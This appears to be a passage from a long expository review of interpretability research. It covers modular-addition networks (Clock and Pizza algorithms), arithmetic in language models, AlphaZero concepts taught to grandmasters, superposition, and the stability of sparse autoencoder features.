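
Clock time is a familiar example of modular addition. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Musical notes work the same way, so seven semitones above A (9) is E (4).

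In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers had one-hot codes, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. The network had 512 hidden units after its attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

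Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network did it. Let *a* and *b* be the two numbers, and let *w* be 2π*k*/113, where the frequency *k* is a whole number. The method has four steps:

1. Turn *a* and *b* into the angles *wa* and *wb*, and represent each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Combine them using the school identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
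3. For every possible answer *c*, calculate cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*). This is 1 if *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the results and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network never has to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through a whole number of circles.

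The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough in principle, but the right answer would beat some wrong answers by only a tiny margin. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59.

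Most of the hidden units specialised in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula using only that frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. A wave of frequency 14 repeats about every 8.07 numbers, so a unit that responds most strongly to 0 also responds strongly to 8, 16 and 24, and much less to 4. Such a unit groups roughly every eighth number together, which people would not choose to do for addition.

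Nanda and colleagues tested this interpretation by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it. The network's performance also depended almost entirely on the ten directions in its hidden activity that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Restricting the activity to those directions halved the error, and removing only those directions made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

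The method is an unfamiliar way to add, but people knew the mathematics behind it long before the network was trained. Recognising it still took a lot of manual work, even in a network this small. A partition in a large network could be just as easy to understand in principle and still go unnoticed.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, soon argued that similar networks could use a different algorithm. They called the method above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction indicates the correct sum.

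Averaging fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a network whose attention layer gave fixed, equal weight to both numbers. When they reduced its input code to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between the numbers. Accuracy was higher with three circles, at 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

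A simple calculation shows how one hidden unit can do something like this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse networks whose hidden units add a wave for *a* to the same wave for *b*. The starting position of the wave is its phase, φ. The unit's total is

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)

Squaring the total gives

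2 cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (1 + cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ))

The last term is the useful one, a wave in the sum *a* + *b*. The factor in front depends on the difference between the numbers and is zero when they are opposite each other on the circle. The 1 in the brackets isn't useful, but it cancels out across many units with evenly spread phases. The formula also predicts that the phase of a unit's outgoing weights is twice that of its incoming weights. He and colleagues found this doubling in trained networks, even though those networks used rectified linear units instead of squaring.

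They also explain why each hidden unit ends up with a single frequency. At the start of training, a unit's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The one that starts out strongest and best aligned with the outgoing weights then grows much faster than the rest. In a network that added numbers modulo 23, each of the 512 hidden units ended up with one frequency, and together they covered all 11 possible frequencies. Which units got which frequency depended on the random start.

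*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a modular addition network with only one hidden unit need not settle on a single frequency.

### Do similar networks really use different algorithms?

Two papers from 2025 dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped hidden units by frequency and, for every pair of numbers, plotted the total inputs to each group's units as a single point. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, the points formed nearly the same flat disc, and two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation. Hundreds of further networks, trained from different random starts, gave similar results.

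The points lay on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, only when the network received the two numbers' codes side by side rather than added or mixed together first. They formed this shape because the network kept a separate angle for each number. The disc is a flattened version of this torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

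Their evidence about the hidden layer is convincing, but it may not settle whether the algorithms are the same. Zhong and colleagues had also measured how much the score for the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers, and their two example networks differed widely on that measure. Networks can start from the same geometry and still process it differently later. These networks therefore share one solution when compared by the groups their hidden units form, but may have two when compared by how the output depends on the input.

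McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the shared solution in terms of groups of numbers, similar to Dawson's note classes. Suppose the network adds modulo 66 and a hidden unit has a wave of frequency 11. The wave repeats every six numbers, so 0, 6, 12 and so on all get the same value, and the unit sorts the 66 numbers into exactly six classes according to their remainder when divided by six. Notes four semitones apart form remainder classes in the same way.

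If the network adds modulo 67 instead, the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers and no two numbers get exactly the same value. The unit still responds to numbers that fall at nearly the same point in the wave's cycle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset, after the mathematical name for an exact remainder class. Each frequency narrows the answer to one of these groups, and the network finds the answer where the groups overlap. In the same way, remainders on division by 3 and by 4 together identify a note. They show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so multiplying the modulus by ten adds a fixed number of frequencies.

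This description makes the partitions look less strange. Each hidden unit has a blurred version of a grouping that mathematicians have used for centuries. The blurred grouping is awkward to list because it has no sharp edge and its members are not evenly spaced, but unlike an arbitrary set of numbers, it follows from a short formula.

The number of hidden units that take part in the computation is much less stable than the algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 with various learning procedures. Every procedure that led to late generalisation also led to waves. With a standard optimizer, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer, and about 84 units were nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every hidden unit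 received a learning signal of the same size, the equivalent of 254 units took part. Accuracy on new pairs dropped slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

The concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast as the spread-out ones, largely by using their idle units, but the spread-out networks were more robust when the researchers deleted units at random. So when a network uses only part of a layer, that may reflect the optimizer more than arithmetic.

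### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, without being trained specifically on modular addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as generalised helices, which combine a line with a circle. A number's position along the line gives its overall size, and its position around the circle repeats at regular intervals. According to the paper, the models add by rotating these helices, as in the Clock algorithm.

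Decimal notation has the same structure. A circle that repeats every ten numbers puts 7, 17 and 27 at the same angle, so it groups numbers by their last digit. A second circle that repeats every hundred also takes the tens digit into account. People chose these partitions when they adopted decimal notation, and they are much more familiar than a grouping of roughly every eighth number out of 113.

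The models could in principle add using only the line, as people do with a slide rule. The paper suggests that they use circles because circles are more accurate, and gives preliminary evidence that one of the models, GPT-J, would make considerably more errors with the line alone. This is plausible, since a small error in position along a long line can easily turn 57 into 58, while a circle with only ten positions, one for each last digit, keeps the digits far apart.

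The dispute over small networks is a reason for some caution about the Clock label. The Clock and the Pizza both start with numbers on circles, so finding circles in a model does not show how it combines the numbers. The three models are also much smaller than today's leading ones, which may also use other methods.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In music and arithmetic, researchers judged for themselves whether people could understand a network's partitions. Chess has allowed a more direct test, because experts can try to learn the partitions.

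DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and became much stronger than any human player. Its neural network takes in a position, estimates who is winning and picks out promising moves, which the program then explores by looking ahead. Nanda and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that AlphaZero acquired many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000.

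In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not already have. They searched for directions in the network's hidden activity rather than single units. A candidate direction had to separate the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from inferior alternatives it had considered and rejected.

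They then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they compared the hidden activity produced by AlphaZero's own games with that produced by human games, and kept concepts whose directions were easier to reconstruct from the activity in AlphaZero's games.

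In the human study, four of the world's top grandmasters each chose moves in positions that illustrated several concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, with no explanation in words. Finally, they chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last stage than in the first, though some improved more than others.

This is encouraging, but four players is a very small sample. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to go up or down, all four would improve one time in 16. There was no untaught group to show how much players improve just by getting used to such positions. The players might also have learned something more general, such as being more willing to consider moves that look wrong at first. A better test would teach some grandmasters one set of concepts and the rest another, then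 test everyone on both. If the teaching works, players should improve more on the concepts they studied.

The filter for teachability also limits what the study can show. Schut and colleagues had good reason to use it, since they wanted concepts that would help people, and very strong players have little time. But if AlphaZero has concepts that nobody could learn from a few examples, the filter would probably have removed them before any grandmaster saw them. The study therefore supports the claim that the best human players can learn *some* of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't show how many, or whether a club player could learn them too.

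Choosing the right move is also different from stating the concept. A chord class and a wave over the numbers from 0 to 112 each have a rule that anyone can check. The grandmasters had only examples, and they may have learned to recognise a kind of position without being able to say what its members have in common. Chess players do this with many of their own concepts. For example, a strong player often sees at once that a position is dangerous and has to search for the reasons afterwards.

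## Single units and directions in large networks

Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's concepts in directions rather than single units. Many researchers who study large networks now do the same, partly because of a long dispute about image networks. Hinton could read a hidden unit from its weights because its inputs came from units that stood for named people. Most units in a large network receive their input from other hidden units, so researchers usually have to judge them by their responses to sample inputs.

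### Random directions in image networks

A common way to interpret a hidden unit was to find the images that activate it most strongly and look for something they have in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tried this with single units and with random directions, which are randomly weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. If so, we learn no more about the network by calling a unit a lamp detector than by labelling a random direction.

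Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a score:

1. They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.
2. For each unit, they found the level of activity that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images, and marked the areas above that level.
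3. They divided the area that the marked regions share with a concept by the total area that either covers. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
4. They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the ratio was above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

The threshold is low. If the lamps in the images cover the same total area as a unit's marked regions, a ratio of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the marked area shows lamps. That is about 15 times the share expected by chance, but a unit counted as a "lamp detector" may still respond mostly to other things. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

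They then tested Szegedy and colleagues' claim on AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained to recognise types of places. When they randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The next layer can undo a rotation, so the network need not lose accuracy. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the upper layers from scratch on rotated activity. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when retrained without the rotation.

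This is good evidence that units are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions, and that a network can be accurate without interpretable units. The score only covers concepts on the list, so a rotated direction might respond consistently to something that has no label. Even so, the units much more often matched concepts people have already named than the random directions did.

The training method and the task both affect how many detectors a network has. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales each unit's activity during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets training rotate the layer more easily. Networks that learned to recognise places had more detectors than networks that learned to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a bedroom involves recognising beds and lamps. A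 network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its input contained no colour.

### Judging a unit by its strongest responses

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the strongest responses and acknowledged that this doesn't explain what happens for other inputs. Zhou and colleagues give an example from a rotated layer. The top images for one direction consistently show heads, so a person judging by eye would call it a head detector, but its score over the whole dataset is low.

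A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 photographs contain a lamp, and the 15 photographs that activate a unit most all show lamps. The unit is also clearly active for 5,000 photographs, of which 600 contain a lamp. A researcher who looks only at the top 15 would label the unit "lamp", but 88% of the photographs that activate it have no lamp, and it misses 400 of the 1,000 that do. Network dissection only partly solves this problem. It uses the whole dataset but counts only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activity, and weaker activity can still affect the output.

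Some units respond to unrelated things even at their highest activations. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes generating images that strongly activate units near the end of an image network. For one unit, the process produced a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever the starting image.

Researchers using network dissection have continued to find units with clear labels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many of them in the leading image classifiers and generators of the time, and studies their roles by changing the units as well as labeling them. So large networks can have readable units, but that doesn't explain why the same network might also have a unit that responds to both dogs and bathtubs.

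### Three features in two units

One explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units. Suppose a network has to represent dogs, bathtubs and violins with only two units, whose activity can be negative. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two: (0.5, 0.87) for dogs, (0.5, −0.87) for bathtubs and (−1, 0) for violins. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activities by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with 0:

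| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog reading | Bathtub reading | Violin reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bathtub | 0.50 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and bathtub | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 is equally active for dogs and bathtubs, which are unrelated. They share the unit only because three feature directions have to fit into two dimensions. When a feature occurs alone, its direction still identifies it perfectly.

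The arrangement fails when features occur together, so it suits rare features. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of images, only about 5% of the images that show any of them show more than one. The step that removes negative totals is also essential, because without it a dog would give readings of −0.5 for both bathtub and violin. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues more generally that it would be hard for a purely linear network to use overlapping directions without such interference harming its performance.

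Larger layers have much more room. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for directions at right angles. In a layer of 100 units, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.1 of zero, so thousands of features can share the layer if few are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

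**x** = *a*₁**f**₁ + *a*₂**f**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**f**ₘ

where **x** is the layer's activity, the **f**s are the feature directions and *m* is much larger than the number of units. The *a*s are the strengths of the features, most of them zero for any given input.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the reason units are hard to read, researchers need a way to find the feature directions without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do this. It is a second network that learns to copy the activity of one layer of the first. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

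**z** = σ(**W**ₑₙ꜀**h** + **b**ₑₙ꜀)

**ĥ** = **W**dec**z** + **b**dec

Here **h** is the layer's activity and **ĥ** is the copy. The list **z** contains the activities of the autoencoder's own hidden units, called latents, which usually far outnumber the units in the layer. The function σ sets many of them to zero and leaves none negative. Each latent has a direction, given by its outgoing weights. In the basic version, training minimises

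‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first part penalises errors in the copy, the second penalises active latents, and α sets the balance between them. A popular variant called TopK drops the second part and keeps only the *k* most active latents.

In the example above, an autoencoder with three latents could learn the dog, bathtub and violin directions. But the latents are also hidden units trained by backpropagation, so they can be as hard to interpret, and as dependent on the random seed, as the units they are supposed to explain.

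*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents some early evidence against a single correct set of features. It reports a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve that would indicate a correct number of active features.

The penalty can also favour latents that people wouldn't choose. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention an autoencoder with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the direction for the initial letter is (1, 0) and the direction for everything else the model represents about lions is (0, 1), so that "lion" produces the activity (1, 1). Two latents along these directions copy it perfectly at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, leaving out the factor α. A single lion latent along the diagonal also copies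 it perfectly, but its penalty is only √2, or about 1.41, so the latent for L is inactive when the word is "lion".

In one example of what researchers call absorption, an autoencoder latent looks like a detector for words that start with L, and only such words activate it, but its actual partition is "starts with L, except *lion*". That rule is easy to state, but people would not choose it. A related problem is splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one general latent with several specific ones, so the list of features depends partly on how many latents the researcher chose.

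### Training the autoencoder again

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls agreement between training runs a "bare minimum" requirement, since runs that disagree can't all have found the true features. In these runs, the language model stays the same, and only the autoencoder used to read it is retrained from different starting weights. Retraining an exclusive-or network, by contrast, may change the network's own hidden code.

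Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They matched each latent in one with a latent in the other, and counted the two as shared if their incoming and outgoing weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their latents in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these had excellent descriptions, so a clear description does not mean another run would find the same feature.

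Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training 96 times on GPT-2, an older language model. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Type | Average active latents | Variation in activity explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
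| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most repeatable type made the least accurate copies. More training made TopK more stable, but about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Removing the unstable latents damaged the model much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

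Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same region of the layer's activity, though their individual directions differ. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a plane. The first 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane but divided it differently each time, as if the directions within it had been rotated.

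The amount of training data has a similar effect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Those trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations nearly as accurately. But for one common type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, only 2%, 17% and 29% of their latents, respectively, closely matched one in the 500-million-token version. More data also did not consistently reduce absorption.

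Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both autoencoders. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights, which would make matches more likely.

### Readable features in a random network

Elman's word clusters left open whether an untrained network would produce similar groups. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about sparse autoencoders. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the models' activations. They then had a language model describe each latent from examples, and measured how well the description predicted where the latent was active.

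In many cases, especially for larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. A random network still turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can easily find a latent for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it occurred, the scores fell nearly to chance.

The latents themselves did differ. In the trained models, those in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while those in the random models mostly responded to one or a few words. A good description score shows that people can describe a latent, but not that the model learned anything by training. Gerasimov and colleagues' stability test did distinguish trained models from random ones. With a random GPT-2, few latents reappeared across runs, although their descriptions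 could still score well.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as is probably true of language, all four types explained about 71% of the variation. The TopK type recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's latents match the true features.

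They also tested autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B after restricting what they could learn. In one version, each latent's outgoing direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It did almost as well as normal training on three measures and slightly better on the fourth:

| Measure | Normal training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
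| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These directions were less random than they sound, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part, at right angles to the random part, that is three-quarters as long. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, variation explained fell to 0.58 and fact editing to about 0.6. Learning clearly contributes something, but the usual scores are a poor measure of how much. Finding a concept with one latent is a particularly easy test, because among tens of thousands of latents a few will match almost any concept by chance. Even completely frozen directions could do as well as normally trained ones on this test.

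### Changing a feature

The fact-editing score comes from an intervention, such as replacing some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the latents separate facts cleanly, the model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

Interventions are better evidence than descriptions that a network uses a latent, but the table shows that they don't establish what the latent represents. Training on examples determines which latents are swapped in the test, and with so many available, it can probably produce a combination that works even if no single latent corresponds to a country.

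A latent can also have the right direction and no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that up to 77% of the features that a poor autoencoder appeared to recover were causally inert, compared with 9% for an excellent one. Some inert latents matched a feature's direction almost perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite problem in small networks, where a hard feature accounted for little of the activity but had a large effect on the output. These results are a good reason to test each latent's effect directly before relying on its label.

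### Features that are curved

The most developed defence of sparse autoencoders is that researchers expect too much of single latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour. In Llama 3.1 8B, these concepts form smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. The days of the week, for instance, lie on a loop. Gradually moving the model's activity from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday smoothly changed the probabilities of its answers, so the model uses these shapes.

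Colour shows why such a shape would give different latents in different runs. Suppose a model represents hue as a circle and every hue is equally common. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild any hue by mixing the nearest two. One run might use red, green and blue, and another yellow, cyan and magenta. Both sets work equally well, and people have words for all six colours. But the nearest directions in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the usual test would count none of them as shared.

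These three directions have the same arrangement as those for dogs, bathtubs and violins. The directions alone therefore can't show whether a model has three separate features or one circular one. Telling these cases apart requires checking which latents are active together and whether the points between them also occur.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways for an autoencoder to represent a curve. A small group of latents can jointly represent the whole curve, or each latent can represent its own stretch. In practice, they found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping latents. One latent might, for example, respond to ages from 34 to 47, a partition with no obvious use. Increasing a single latent can also push the activity off the curve, which would explain why attempts to control a model through one latent often work badly.

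They argue that many of the negative results reflect this mismatch rather than a failure of the autoencoders. This explanation is convincing for much of the disagreement between runs, and the repeatable regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found support it. It is less convincing for why latents from random networks get good descriptions. Accepting it also means giving up the original hope that each latent would be one of the model's own concepts.

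Critics and defenders of SAEs now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Korznikov and colleagues say their results are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and Paulo and Belrose still consider the features a useful way to divide up a model's activity. They mostly disagree about what to use instead of a single latent from a single run. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of latents whose activity is related. Gerasimov and colleagues pool latents from many runs and keep the ones that recur. In their tests, this gave a more repeatable set with almost no loss of accuracy.

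### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can train a model so that its own units are easier to interpret, instead of using a second network to interpret a finished model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small language models that write Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

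Limiting the number of nonzero weights is a much stronger constraint than Hinton's weight decay, which doesn't discourage rotations of a layer. A rotation usually makes zero weights nonzero, so the limit favours some sets of units over others.

Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a model that could do each of 20 simple tasks. In sparse models, these parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The model had a unit that was active for both kinds of opening mark, and another that was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer used the first unit to find the opening mark and copied the second unit's activity to the place where the closing mark was due.

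They checked such parts by holding everything else in the model at its average activity, and the model could still do the task. Removing only the small part severely harmed its performance. For another task, understanding the units let them predict a mistake. The model calculated how deeply one list was nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. They therefore expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

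This is among the best evidence that units in a language model can have simple meanings that the model uses. But Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks they studied in detail because the tasks looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Only some of the units kept the same meaning throughout the training text. Sparse models are also very inefficient, and it remains difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues think they will probably never match the most capable models.

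Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested readability without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it did not. A good rule recovers most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that had a good rule:

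| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, across ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (ordinary) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and it helps more under stricter tests. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule. But even in a model built to be readable, 85% of the nonzero weights had no short description that held up reliably on new text. Those weights may follow longer rules, or rules that the language model failed to find.

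## Large models and people sorting the same images and words

We can't tell from even a good description of a single unit whether the whole network groups things the way people do. Researchers can test this by giving people and the network the same sorting task, as they did with small networks. With thousands of everyday objects, nobody can list all the possible groupings, so researchers ask one simple question many times and work out the groupings from the answers.

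### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Each object provides context for comparing the other two. People would probably group a cat with a lobster if the third object were a fire engine, but not if it were a dog.

Researchers have collected 4.7 million of these judgements for THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects. More than a billion sets of three are possible, so the judgements cover less than half a percent of them, and a statistical model has to predict the rest.

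The model gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension. To find how similar two objects are, it multiplies their values on each dimension and adds up the products, written **y***ᵢ* · **y***ⱼ*. The probability that people will pair objects *i* and *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

exp(**y***ᵢ* · **y***ⱼ*) / (exp(**y***ᵢ* · **y***ⱼ*) + exp(**y***ᵢ* · **y***ₖ*) + exp(**y***ⱼ* · **y***ₖ*))

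For example, suppose the two dimensions are "animal" and "red". A cat has the values (2, 0), a lobster (1.5, 1) and a fire engine (0, 2). The products are 3 for cat and lobster, 2 for lobster and fire engine, and 0 for cat and fire engine, so the fire engine is the odd one out with a probability of 71%. If we double every value for "red", the product for lobster and fire engine rises to 8, and the cat becomes the odd one out with a probability of 99%. Two observers can therefore recognise the same properties but sort the objects differently because they weight those properties differently.

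Fitting the model means adjusting the numbers until they predict the recorded choices. Rotating all the lists together would leave every product the same, so without further constraints the individual dimensions would mean nothing, like the units of a linear hidden layer. The method therefore forbids negative values and pushes most values towards zero, because few rotations would preserve both properties.

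### Cages among the animals

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied this method to people and to VGG-16, an image network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each set of three images, they multiplied the activities in the network's last hidden layer for each pair, unit by unit, and added up the products. They took the pair with the highest total as the network's choice of which two images belonged together. Twenty million such choices gave 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 for people.

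Many of the network's dimensions have familiar labels, such as food, technology, green and round. Two raters from the laboratory judged whether each dimension was mainly semantic (about what the object is), mainly visual, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while visual and mixed dimensions were much more common in the network. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

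The similarities between objects in the network correlated at 0.55 with those in people. When Mahner and colleagues matched individual dimensions, the best pairs reached 0.80, and the remaining pairs matched gradually less well.

Even the well-matched dimensions differed between the network and people. The network's animal dimension, for example, gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. A dimension for stringy things included objects that were merely thin and curved. Only an object-by-object comparison with people revealed these mismatches. The usual interpretability checks had supported the labels. Heat maps highlighted sensible parts of the images, and artificial images generated to score high on a dimension fitted its label.

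The network also often picked the same odd one out as people but relied on different dimensions to do so. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual or mixed ones for the network. Agreement on the odd one out is therefore weak evidence that people and the network share a partition, just as DIVA's human-like learning speeds were.

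### Dimensions that only one network has

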